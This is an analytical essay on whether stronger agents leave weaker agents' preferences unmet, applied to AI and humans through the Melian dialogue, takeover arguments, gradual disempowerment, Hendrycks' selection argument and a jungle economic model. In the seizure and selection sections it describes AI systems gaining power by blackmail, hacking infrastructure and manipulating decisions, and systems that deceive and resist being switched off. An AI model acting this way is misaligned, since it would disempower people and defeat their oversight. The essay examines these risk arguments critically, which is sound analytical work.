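# Whether competition among agents of differing capability leaves the preferences of weaker agents unmet

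## The argument and its premises

Most people expect that when agents compete for the same things, the less capable ones will lose. A more exact version of this expectation appears in political thought and, more recently, in writing about artificial intelligence. In this version, if competing agents can be ranked by capability, a weaker agent gets what it wants only by luck, or because a stronger agent's goals happen to require or include it. Writers on AI have used this kind of reasoning to predict that humans will lose out to more capable systems. The argument needs several premises, and some are much easier to believe than others.

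Three siblings, aged sixteen, twelve and seven, all want the only front passenger seat in a car. The eldest wants the legroom, the middle one wants to control the radio, and the youngest gets sick in the back. The eldest can push either of the others aside, and the middle one can push the youngest aside, so the eldest rides in front. Because there is only one seat, the middle sibling gains nothing from being stronger than the youngest. The youngest may still have a tolerable journey. The eldest might open his window because he is hot, and the fresh air might settle her stomach. Or he might give her the seat because he is fond of her, or because he would have to clean the car if she were sick. But if the case is as the argument describes, she cannot secure a tolerable journey by her own efforts.

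### Agents, preferences and capability

An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a firm, a state, or an AI system. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a similarly broad definition of a goal-directed system. A system counts if it ranks states of affairs and acts to make the higher-ranked ones more likely. Humans count too, even though they are inconsistent.

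A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, and it is met when the higher-ranked outcome occurs, whatever the cause. Neither definition requires the agent to have an inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the preferences of both humans and AI systems as a summary of what they reliably do.

Capability is an agent's ability to bring about the outcomes it wants, despite any opposition. Intelligence is only part of this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and an agent can have plenty of that skill without money, an army or allies. According to the AI Impacts page, many things besides intelligence help an agent gather resources, and the usual argument about AI assumes that a lead in intelligence eventually outweighs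 them all.

Competition, finally, is a situation in which agents make claims on scarce things that cannot all be granted.

If capability is defined this way, it is almost true by definition that the stronger agent prevails, because "stronger" just means "able to prevail". One would still have to show that the same agent prevails in one conflict after another, and that it does so with little loss to itself. If strength is measured by something else, such as intelligence, wealth or warships, it is an open question whether the agent with more of it wins at all.

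### The five premises

1. *Ranking.* The agents stand in one order of capability, and that order holds in every conflict that matters.
2. *Conflict.* Their preferences make competing claims on scarce things.
3. *Decisiveness.* In a conflict the stronger side gets its way, at negligible cost to itself.
4. *Appetite.* The stronger agents still want more when they reach what the weaker ones need.

*Conclusion.* A weaker agent's preference is met only by chance or through a stronger agent's goals.

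5. *Indifference.* The stronger agents' goals neither include nor need the weaker agents' preferences.

"One order" in premise 1 means that one can compare any two agents, and that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. In the conclusion, a weaker agent's preference is met *by chance* if stronger agents produce an outcome that satisfies it without considering it. It is met *through a stronger agent's goals* if a stronger agent cares about that preference, needs the weaker agent for something, or acts on its behalf.

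Suppose a weaker agent W wants an outcome that requires some scarce thing, and a stronger agent S has a use for the same thing (premise 2). S still wants more when it gets to that thing (premise 4). S outranks W in this conflict, as in all others (premise 1), so S takes the thing and loses almost nothing by doing so (premise 3). S then decides what happens to it. If W's preferred outcome still comes about, either S took W into account or it did not.

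W can be lucky even when it conflicts with S, because they conflict over means, such as a seat, land or energy, while their preferences concern outcomes. What S does with the means may happen to suit W, as with the eldest sibling's open window.

Premises 1 to 4 leave open whether W does badly. A seven-year-old with a devoted elder brother fits all four, yet she may ride in front every time. Premise 5 rules out such cases, which turns a conditional conclusion into a prediction of loss. Strictly, the prediction also depends on chance, since S may satisfy W by accident. If S picks among ten equally likely outcomes without regard to W, W gets its way one time in ten when only one outcome suits it, but nine times in ten when nine do. Anyone who predicts loss is therefore also assuming that the weaker agent's wants are fairly particular and that the stronger agent's projects seldom serve them by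 accident.

### Taking the premises away

If any one of the first four premises goes, the youngest sibling can get what she wants by her own doing.

Without ranking, there is no single order of strength. The youngest might lose every shoving match and still win every argument over the music, because she can wail the longest and that is what decides the dispute. Without conflict, as when the family hires a van with a front bench wide enough for three, she can sit in front with the others. Without decisiveness, the eldest can have the seat only after ten minutes of struggle and a bitten hand, so for a short drive he decides against it, even if he isn't fond of her and wants nothing from her. If appetite fails, the eldest tires of the legroom after an hour and the middle one tires of the radio after another, so she has the seat for the last hour of a three-hour drive.

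A defender of the argument could reply that she also gets the last hour by "chance", since her brothers weren't thinking of her when they left the seat. But if "chance" covers whatever stronger agents leave behind, it covers much of what anyone gets, and much of that is dependable. The conclusion would then give a weaker agent no reason to expect its preferences to go unmet. The word is better kept for outcomes in which the weaker agent's own choice played no part.

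### The Melian dialogue

Thucydides gives an early version of the argument in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, in his account of a negotiation. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent a force to Melos, a Spartan island colony that would not submit to the Athenian empire. The Athenian envoys declined to talk about justice. They told the Melian leaders that questions of right arise only between evenly matched sides, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Later they added a claim close to premise 4 (appetite), saying they believed that gods, and knew that men, "rule wherever they can".

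The Melians tried several ways to avoid submitting to Athens. They offered to stay neutral, which would have removed the conflict. The Athenians answered that a conflict would remain, because their subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. The scarce thing at stake was Athens' reputation, not anything on the island. The Melians warned that even a victory would hurt Athens, because an attack would turn every neutral city into an enemy. They added that luck in war sometimes favors the outnumbered side, and they counted on Sparta to rescue its kin. The Athenian envoys replied that only people with reserves can safely rely on hope.

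However, the Athenians did not hold premise 5 (indifference). Thucydides reports that they told the Melians Athens would gain by not destroying them, and offered to let Melos keep its land if it paid tribute. Melos could therefore have kept some of what it wanted because this served Athens's goals. The Athenians also did not rule everywhere they could, since by their own account the free peoples of the mainland gave them little alarm. The Melians refused the terms and the Athenians laid siege. Melos surrendered the following winter, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. This outcome fits the argument, though it also depended on the Spartans not coming to help Melos.

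### Where the modern premises come from

No single text sets out all five premises, so they are reconstructed here from several. Mohseni's paper comes closest. Mohseni argues that a relationship with AI leaves humans better off than before only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. He identifies two sources of leverage: the AI's dependence on what humans supply (premise 5 here) and the losses humans can impose if bargaining fails (premise 3). He assumes, rather than derives, that both shrink as capability grows. He also explicitly states a form of premise 4, which he calls a "premise of insatiable goals": as an AI system becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans place on that unit. He grants that this premise could be false.

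Other writers hold weaker versions of the argument. In a 2021 remark that AI Impacts reproduces, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a future that is a compromise between what humans want and what AI systems want, and says it would not be very favourable to humans if the systems were a lot more competent. The weaker side would then get a small share, but the stronger side would not take everything, so premise 3 would hold only in part.

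Much of the support for premises 2, 4 and 5 comes from two theses in Bostrom's paper. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) could be. Bostrom's examples include a very intelligent system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to calculate the decimals of pi. He allows some weak constraints. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He argues that even objective moral facts would not refute the thesis, because an agent could be superb at working out how to achieve its goals but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

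The thesis is relevant to premise 5, but it is a claim about what is possible. If it is true, one cannot infer from an agent's intelligence whether it will care about anyone else. Bostrom thinks people might be able to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he suspects one with a simpler goal would be easier to build.

His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. This thesis is the main reason for thinking that agents with unrelated aims will end up in conflict. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and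 another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably at odds.

Bostrom also uses the thesis to support something like premise 4. He suggests that even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever, using them to check its count again and again, though each check would be worth much less than the one before. This happens only if acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent. If others resist, or if the resources have to be bought, another check soon stops being worth making. Bostrom also notes that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. For agents with modest goals, then, appetite depends on decisiveness, so an argument that has to give up premise 3 may lose much of premise 4 too.

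An agent also won't necessarily do what is useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other aims too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the convergence thesis for agents that maximise expected utility. He finds that it predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This again makes the stronger side's pursuit of power depend partly on how decisively it can win.

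### Losing control, dying out and going without

Discussions of this argument often conflate three outcomes for the weaker agents: losing control of events, dying out, and having their preferences go unmet. Each can occur without the others, and the conclusion above concerns only unmet preferences.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, compare humans surrounded by advanced AI to a child king among far more competent advisers. The king rules in name only. Whether he gets what he wants depends on the advisers, so Grace and Young list "the future will probably be bad for humans" as a separate step, after the loss of control. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, as Thorstad sets it out, also has one premise that humanity will be disempowered and another that this will be a catastrophe. Grace and Young also record a historical objection to the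 step from domination to extinction: powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

An agent may survive with its preferences unmet or die having satisfied them. Subjects of an empire may live long lives under rulers they detest, while a parent who dies rescuing a child gets what she most wanted. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, presents a case for expecting human extinction but puts more weight on the claim that the AI systems would probably create nothing else of significant value in our place.

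Mohseni makes a related distinction between a stronger agent that no longer needs the weaker one and one that leaves it worse off. An AI system that could get all it wanted without taking anything humans have would not need them, but they would be as well off as before. In this report's terms, premises 2 and 4 would not hold. The exception is people who want control for its own sake. Mohseni agrees that satisfying humans who care only about consumption may take few resources if the AI's goals are bounded, but humans who also value being able to correct the AI need it to care enough about them to accept correction, however little it wants.

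## How the argument is used about AI and humans

Writers who treat humans as the weaker agents roughly agree on the outcome but disagree about how it would happen. Some expect AI systems to take control by force or trickery. Others expect firms, governments and ordinary people to hand over work and decisions willingly because AI systems do them better or more cheaply. Eventually, what humans want would make little difference. Still others predict that competition will make AI systems that put their own survival ahead of human interests more common. This report calls these routes seizure, displacement and selection. They rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

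### Seizure

The most general version is the argument from competent non-aligned agents, which AI Impacts set out in 2024. The group assumes that people will eventually build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task and substantially better at some, and that nobody will take special precautions. On this argument, some of these systems will probably pursue goals, and the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad for humans as extinction, because it is hard to find goals that are both useful and safe, and hard to give a system the goals its developers have picked. The last step is that the systems will bring about those outcomes, or at least take control away from humans.

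The argument about AI uses all five premises. Its step about goals relies on conflict, appetite and indifference (premises 2, 4 and 5), since AI Impacts expects most goals to give a system reasons to seek power over everything it can reach. Its last step relies on ranking and decisiveness (premises 1 and 3) and could come true in two ways. An AI system might destroy humanity quickly with technologies it designed, or AI systems might gradually accumulate power and resources.

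In the quick version, the system attacks because humans oppose its goals and so threaten them. This fits a little awkwardly with premise 3. If humans can do the system serious harm, it can win with little loss only by acting before they do. If they can do it no harm, this reason for attacking them disappears, and the argument has to rest on the system wanting resources instead. Bostrom gives that reason in a passage AI Impacts quotes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he says that human bodies contain useful atoms and that humans depend on many more resources a superintelligence could put to other uses.

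The best-known recent case for seizure is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they begin with how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs are good, and nobody needs to understand what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 5 by comparing this process with evolution. Humans who liked sweet food got more energy and survived more often, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no nutritional value. Similarly, an AI system trained to please people could end up with a drive that something quite different from human flourishing satisfies better. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares limited his prediction to AI built with anything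 like modern methods and the current level of understanding.

Another version of the argument compares humans to orangutans. Most people would like orangutans to thrive, other things being equal, but people destroy their habitat anyway because they care more about other uses for the land. The comparison suggests that premise 5 is stronger than it needs to be, since humans aren't wholly indifferent to orangutans. An AI system with a mild fondness for humans could treat them the same way. But the argument then depends more on the system's appetite for resources, because an agent that had run out of other uses for the land would have no reason to override even a mild fondness.

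The seizure could begin over the internet. An AI system might pay people to act for it, or steal secrets and blackmail them. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on X. It asked for money to hire a server, its audience sent donations, and it eventually held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. An AI system could then break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and eventually get control of machinery and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know the details, but they compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program. One can be sure that Stockfish will beat any human without being able to predict its moves, and they think one can be equally sure that a superintelligence would win.

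Chess suits the argument unusually well, though. Both players start with the same pieces, every game is the same kind of contest, and ratings place players in nearly a single order of strength. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore more or less built into the game. The dispute is about whether a struggle between humanity and AI would resemble chess. In discussing the book, the security publication Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

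Their second argument relies less on superior intelligence. They say that even an AI system on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could make many copies of itself almost at once, all working towards one goal, while a human adult takes about twenty years to produce. The copies would also think faster and never need a break. This argument supports the claim of a decisive advantage better than the chess comparison does, but it depends on the system having enough computers to run the copies and on the copies staying loyal to one another.

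### Gaining resources gradually

AI Impacts describes a slower version of the argument from competent non-aligned agents, in which AI systems gradually come to control the future because their greater intelligence makes power and resources more available to them than to humans on average. This version doesn't require an attack, and it needs only a weaker form of premise 3. AI systems don't have to win every conflict outright, as long as they repeatedly gain slightly more than their share.

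In its list of counterarguments, AI Impacts distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share of it later. The second is that whoever is more *intelligent* now will have a larger share of control later, even if they start with less of everything else. Humans start with nearly all the control, so the argument depends on the second claim.

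That claim seems plausible because even a small lead in growth, if it lasts, eventually lets the smaller owner overtake the larger one. As a made-up example, suppose humans own 99 percent of the world's resources and AI systems own 1 percent. If human holdings grow by 3 percent a year and AI holdings by 5 percent, the AI systems overtake humans after about 240 years. If AI holdings grow by 30 percent a year instead, it takes about 20 years.

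But this outcome requires AI systems to keep what they earn. AI Impacts thinks they may not, at least at first. AI systems don't need wages to motivate them, so the proceeds may go to their human owners. A system that writes advertisements gains no power from doing so unless it can make them slightly further its own goals while still doing their job. The law may also deny AI systems property, votes and official positions, and people may treat them with suspicion.

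The calculation also assumes that greater intelligence produces faster growth. Among people, that link looks weak. AI Impacts cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, and notes that elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than their voters. It doubts that humans are too alike for such comparisons to be informative, at least in chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart and rough guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random run from 400 to 2,800. Still, modest gains from a modest lead in intelligence are poor evidence about the gains from a very large one. AI Impacts also accepts that AI systems held back in these ways might take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

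### The second species argument

The usual evidence that more intelligent agents eventually get their way is humanity's position among the animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lays out the reasoning. When humans and other animals want to use the same land differently, humans tend to get their way because they are more cognitively capable. So if another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The final premise is that AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the difficulty of staying in charge of more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem".

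The bare version of the argument relies almost entirely on ranking and decisiveness, with the contest over land serving as the conflict. Nothing in it supports appetite or indifference, so it gives little reason to think that losing control means losing most of the future's value. Other writers fill in some of the gaps. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, argued for conflict in a 2017 blog post, saying that two species that both want to be dominant will clash because only one can have what it wants. Bostrom had defended decisiveness in a 2015 talk. He argued that chimpanzees had good reason to switch humanity off but never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be better at this than humans are.

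In the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 version, humans lose the ability to create a worthwhile future if the AI systems don't want to obey them. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) attributes to him a 2019 version in which more intelligent entities will end up controlling our future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species, and the conclusion "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump.

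One reply is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance in nature. Grace and Young observe that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them. This example refutes any general law that more intelligent species control less intelligent ones, but it is less clear whether it counts against premise 1 or premise 3. Elephants and beetles hardly compete, and an elephant would gain very little by ruling beetles, so the example may show only what happens when premise 2 fails. Someone can accept it and still expect AI systems and humans to want the same land and energy.

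A defender might also say that dominance comes only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and elephants have not. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves humans as the only example of a species crossing the threshold, and it is hard to tell from one example which human ability mattered. AI Impacts notes that a calculator beats every human at sums without dominating anyone. If the ability that mattered was something other than general cleverness, an AI system could surpass humans in most respects and still lack it.

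The more serious reply is that humans may dominate other species mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations, not because individual humans are so clever. AI Impacts compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and from banks, messaging and other means of coordinating with strangers.

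If this is right, being somewhat more intelligent than one human should give an AI system very little advantage by itself. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. A system twice as clever as any human would not get technology twice as good as a result, though it could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses. So the reply is a strong argument against the idea that a single, moderately superhuman system could seize the world on its own.

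This reply is much weaker against large numbers of AI systems that have access to what humans have learned. AI Impacts concedes that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and so may be in an even stronger position than the simple argument from intelligence suggests. Grace and Young also state the second species argument in terms of "cognitive and coordination abilities", so its premise already includes part of the reply. Another part still holds. If power comes from taking part in a society, an AI system's power depends partly on the jobs, rights and trust that people give it. People could refuse to give these, though the next group of writers argues that they won't.

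### Displacement from work and decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the example that driving oneself may soon be a disadvantage, and so become rare. The same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. If AI systems become much better at making decisions, people will hand most decisions over to them wherever competence matters. AI systems will also manipulate situations to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give them. Once they make most decisions, humans will have lost control of the future, and the future will be bad by human standards. An advantage in price or speed might be enough for this to happen, even without better judgement.

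This version of the argument still ranks agents by capability, now as decision-makers. But people hand a decision to a better judge to get more of what they want, so at that point there need be no conflict or contest. Only the part about manipulation involves a conflict that capability decides. The argument leaves unstated how much the more capable agents want. Its last step also rests on an unstated assumption that those agents are indifferent to human preferences, since a future that humans don't control is bad for humans only if whoever controls it doesn't want what humans want.

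AI Impacts notes the obvious reply that people own software far more capable than they are without being disempowered by it, even though it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. A navigation app finds better routes than its owner can, but she still chooses where to go. This works because she can tell whether she has arrived. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has described a case where such checking fails, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews, trial periods and references won't help him much, because a candidate who means to rob him can do as well in them as one who means to look after him. The reply therefore gets weaker as the results of a task get harder for people to judge.

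However, AI Impacts points out that people who can't verify what an AI system will do have a reason to avoid using it, even if it would have done the job well. The eight-year-old could leave the manager's post empty for a while, but not for long if rival companies had already hired their managers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) centres on this kind of pressure and describes how humans could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. The stronger agents in its account are initially economies and states, which are already more powerful than any individual but have served people tolerably well because they need people. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay them because she earns money through useful work herself. In the United States, labour has received about 60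 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a totalitarian state relies on security forces made up of people who can refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues think much of the apparent benevolence of institutions comes from their need for people. They cite states funded by oil and similar revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most government revenue and ran the police, every state could be in that position.

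So they rely almost entirely on one half of premise 5, that the stronger agent needs the weaker agent's cooperation to achieve its goals now but will stop needing it. Unlike with seizure, humans could lose even if each AI system did exactly what its operator asked, because the operators are firms and governments under pressure to outdo one another. Making AI systems obedient would therefore block the route Yudkowsky and Soares describe but not this one.

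Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who resist the pressure to replace humans will eventually lose out to those who don't. They also argue that attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on the state for money and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the payments stopped, they would have less bargaining power than earlier generations had.

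How bad this is depends on which human preferences are at stake. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich and live as well as they do now, while losing their say over where the economy and the state are heading. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists are producing more elaborate and more widely available work than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. People's preferences about their own comfort could be met, but their preferences about the direction of society would not be. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only this worse outcome clearly requires conflict and an unlimited demand for resources, and Kulveit and colleagues give that demand less attention than dependence.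 They expect the incentives for growth to persist after those incentives stop serving human needs, but say little about why an AI-run economy would never have enough.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. He borrows an image from Roland, a historian of war, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour of failure can bring down a sound bank, and in the same way the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social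 singularity, before the AI exists.

Jedlička's charge is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, but they expect these defences to fail. They also suggest that expectations can speed up the process, because people who expect AI to take over a job will stop training for it, which makes the takeover come sooner. Jedlička does show that "those who resist will lose out" is a prediction about politics, and that pointing to a competitive pressure doesn't establish it. He concludes only that more futures are plausible than the gradual scenarios allow, including some in which the trend reverses. He does not argue that humans will come out well.

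### Selection

Neither seizure nor displacement explains why so many AI systems would fail to do what people want, when developers have every reason to build systems that do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that developers' intentions may not matter much in the end.

He points out that natural selection can work without genes, as long as there is variation (individuals differ), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). AI systems could meet all these conditions. Firms and armies will want different systems for different purposes, developers build new systems from old ones or by imitating them, and customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

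The Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes in a population, shows why each condition matters. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the change in its average over one generation is the covariance between the trait and the number of copies each individual leaves, divided by the average number of copies. The covariance is zero if individuals don't differ in the trait, or if the differences don't affect copying. If copies don't resemble their originals, the full formula has a second term that can cancel the change.

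In an example from Hendrycks, some users tell their AI agents never to break the law, and less scrupulous users tell theirs not to get caught. He expects the second kind of agent to do better on the whole because it has more options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of all agents are of the second kind and that users copy them 1.2 times as often as the others. Their share rises to just under 12 percent after one generation, about half after twelve, and about 90 percent after twenty-four. Twenty-four human generations take centuries, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems that redesign themselves could go through that many in minutes.

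Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and are hard to switch off. This mainly explains why such systems might come to want ever more and to disregard humans, even if many developers set out to build something better. He also argues directly that AI systems would outrank humans in capability, because computer hardware is so much faster than neurons. At a million times human speed, a system would do about eleven days of human thinking every second.

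Hendrycks argues that most of the ways evolution produces cooperation would not lead AI systems to cooperate with humans. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and AI systems might cooperate with humans as rarely as humans do with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Groups that cooperate tend to beat groups that don't, but this helps humans only if a group of AI systems does better with humans in it, and Hendrycks compares adding them to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which wouldn't improve the jury.

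The argument is weakest in its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He says that an AI system is often selfish in this sense when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. But a system can do that while giving its buyer exactly what he asked for. Selfishness in this sense is compatible with meeting many human preferences, so it doesn't by itself establish premise 5.

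The effect of selection also depends on who does the selecting. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer died out despite Microsoft's monopoly because it was slow and broke many websites, while Chrome spread because people preferred it. Browsers got better for their users because the users chose which ones survived. The same should hold for AI systems as long as humans choose which ones to copy and can tell good ones from bad.

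Hendrycks answers that a system can spread by merely seeming useful or by being hard to remove, and that human choice counts for less once AI systems design their own successors. Both answers presuppose that people have already lost some of their ability to judge or to choose, which the argument from inferiority and *Gradual Disempowerment* are meant to establish. Selection could then make a loss of control much worse, but it is less convincing as the initial cause. The process depends on competition between the firms and states that build AI, and Hendrycks allows that coordination among them on an unprecedented scale could stop it.

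## A model of agents ranked by strength

Seizure, displacement and selection all end with AI systems ranked above humans. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) presents an economic model that isolates the effect of low rank itself. It describes a society without property rights, in which the strong take what they want from the weak. The model makes most of the assumptions the argument depends on, including that agents have a single ranking, that the stronger side wins without losing anything, and that agents are completely indifferent to those weaker than themselves. Weaker agents in the model still often get what they want.

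### The jungle

The jungle contains a fixed number of agents and a fixed stock of goods. Each agent has preferences over bundles, which are lists of amounts, such as three loaves and two blankets. It cares only about its own bundle, and it prefers more of every good to less, up to the limit set by its consumption set, the set of bundles it is able to consume. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that this set is bounded, so no agent can consume an unlimited amount of any good.

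The agents are ranked by a strength relation that is complete, transitive, and known to everyone. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has, at no loss to itself. In a later textbook treatment, *No Prices No Games!*, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) picture the stronger agent arriving at the weaker one's door, and the weaker one recognizing the other's strength and leaving. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention nonphysical kinds of strength, including charm, persuasiveness, and the seniority that gets someone the best space in an office car park.

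"Equilibrium in the Jungle" doesn't explain where strength comes from or let agents form alliances. It defends both choices by comparison with the standard economic model of a market, which takes as given who owns what at the start and also has people acting alone. The jungle model is the same, except that a ranking of agents by strength replaces the initial property.

Premises 1 and 3 (ranking and decisiveness) hold in the jungle in their purest form. Premise 5 (indifference) also holds, because agents care only about their own bundles and the stock of goods doesn't depend on the weak cooperating. The model leaves premises 2 and 4 (conflict and appetite) open. They depend on the quantity of goods, what the agents like, and how much each can use, all of which can vary while the ranking stays fixed.

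### Choosing in order of strength

A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which no agent prefers another bundle that it could assemble and consume. An agent can assemble a bundle from its own goods and either those of one weaker agent or those that nobody holds.

One way to find an equilibrium is to let the agents choose in order of strength. The strongest picks its favourite bundle from the whole stock, then each of the others picks from what is left, down to the weakest. Economists call this a serial dictatorship. The result is an equilibrium because each agent chose before any weaker agent did. If it had wanted anything that a weaker agent later took, it would already have taken it.

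Richter and Rubinstein describe a jungle in which the goods are houses, each agent can occupy only one, and agents don't take turns choosing. Everyone starts out homeless. At each stage, every homeless agent goes to its favourite house among those that are empty or have a weaker occupant. If several go to the same house, the strongest moves in, evicting any occupant, and the others stay homeless. Weak agents may therefore live in good houses for a while before losing them. With *n* agents and *n* houses, the process settles within *n* stages on the same allocation that choosing in order of strength would have produced.

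With houses, this is also the only equilibrium, provided that no agent is indifferent between two of them. If there were two equilibria, the strongest agent whose house differed between them would prefer one of its two houses. Every agent above it would have the same house in both equilibria, so in the one where it had the worse house, a weaker agent would have the better one. The stronger agent would take that house, so that allocation could not be an equilibrium.

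For divisible goods, such as grain or land, the result also requires a condition that Piccione and Rubinstein call smoothness. Roughly, an agent's willingness to swap one good for another must change gradually, and so must the limits on what it can consume. The condition is needed because, under their definition, an agent can rob only one other agent at a time. In an example from Richter and Rubinstein, there is one unit each of three goods, and each of three agents can consume one unit in total. An equal mixture of all three goods is slightly better than a full unit of one, but a mixture of only two is no better. If each agent holds all of one good, the strongest gains nothing by robbing either of the others, since it would need goods from both. This allocation is therefore an equilibrium, although all three agents would prefer the equal mixture. If an agent can rob several weaker ones at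 once, smoothness is not needed, and choosing in order of strength gives the only equilibrium as long as every agent has a single favourite bundle when its turn comes.

### Efficiency and fairness

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that choosing in order of strength is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division of the same goods would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Their proof starts with any alternative that makes nobody worse off. The strongest agent already has its favourite bundle, so the alternative must give it the same one. The second strongest already has its favourite among the bundles that this leaves possible, so its bundle can't change either. The same reasoning applies to each agent down the ranking, so the alternative must be identical to the original division.

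Pareto efficiency does not measure fairness. An allocation in which one agent has everything and has a use for all of it is efficient, because giving any of it to someone else would make that agent worse off. When the goods are houses, every efficient allocation is a jungle equilibrium under some order of strength, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

Rubinstein intended this result partly as satire. When he lectures on the model, he asks the audience to imagine an introductory economics course at the "University of the Jungle". Economists often recommend markets by citing a theorem that market outcomes are efficient, and a similar theorem holds for the jungle. He argues that how we judge either system depends on what we think of its initial distribution of wealth or power.

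Serial dictatorship is a respectable procedure when strength doesn't affect the order. *Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2024) describes drawing the order at random as the obvious way to make the procedure fair. A university might assign student rooms this way. Once the order is settled, the lottery and the jungle are equally efficient, and they differ in fairness only because they set the order differently.

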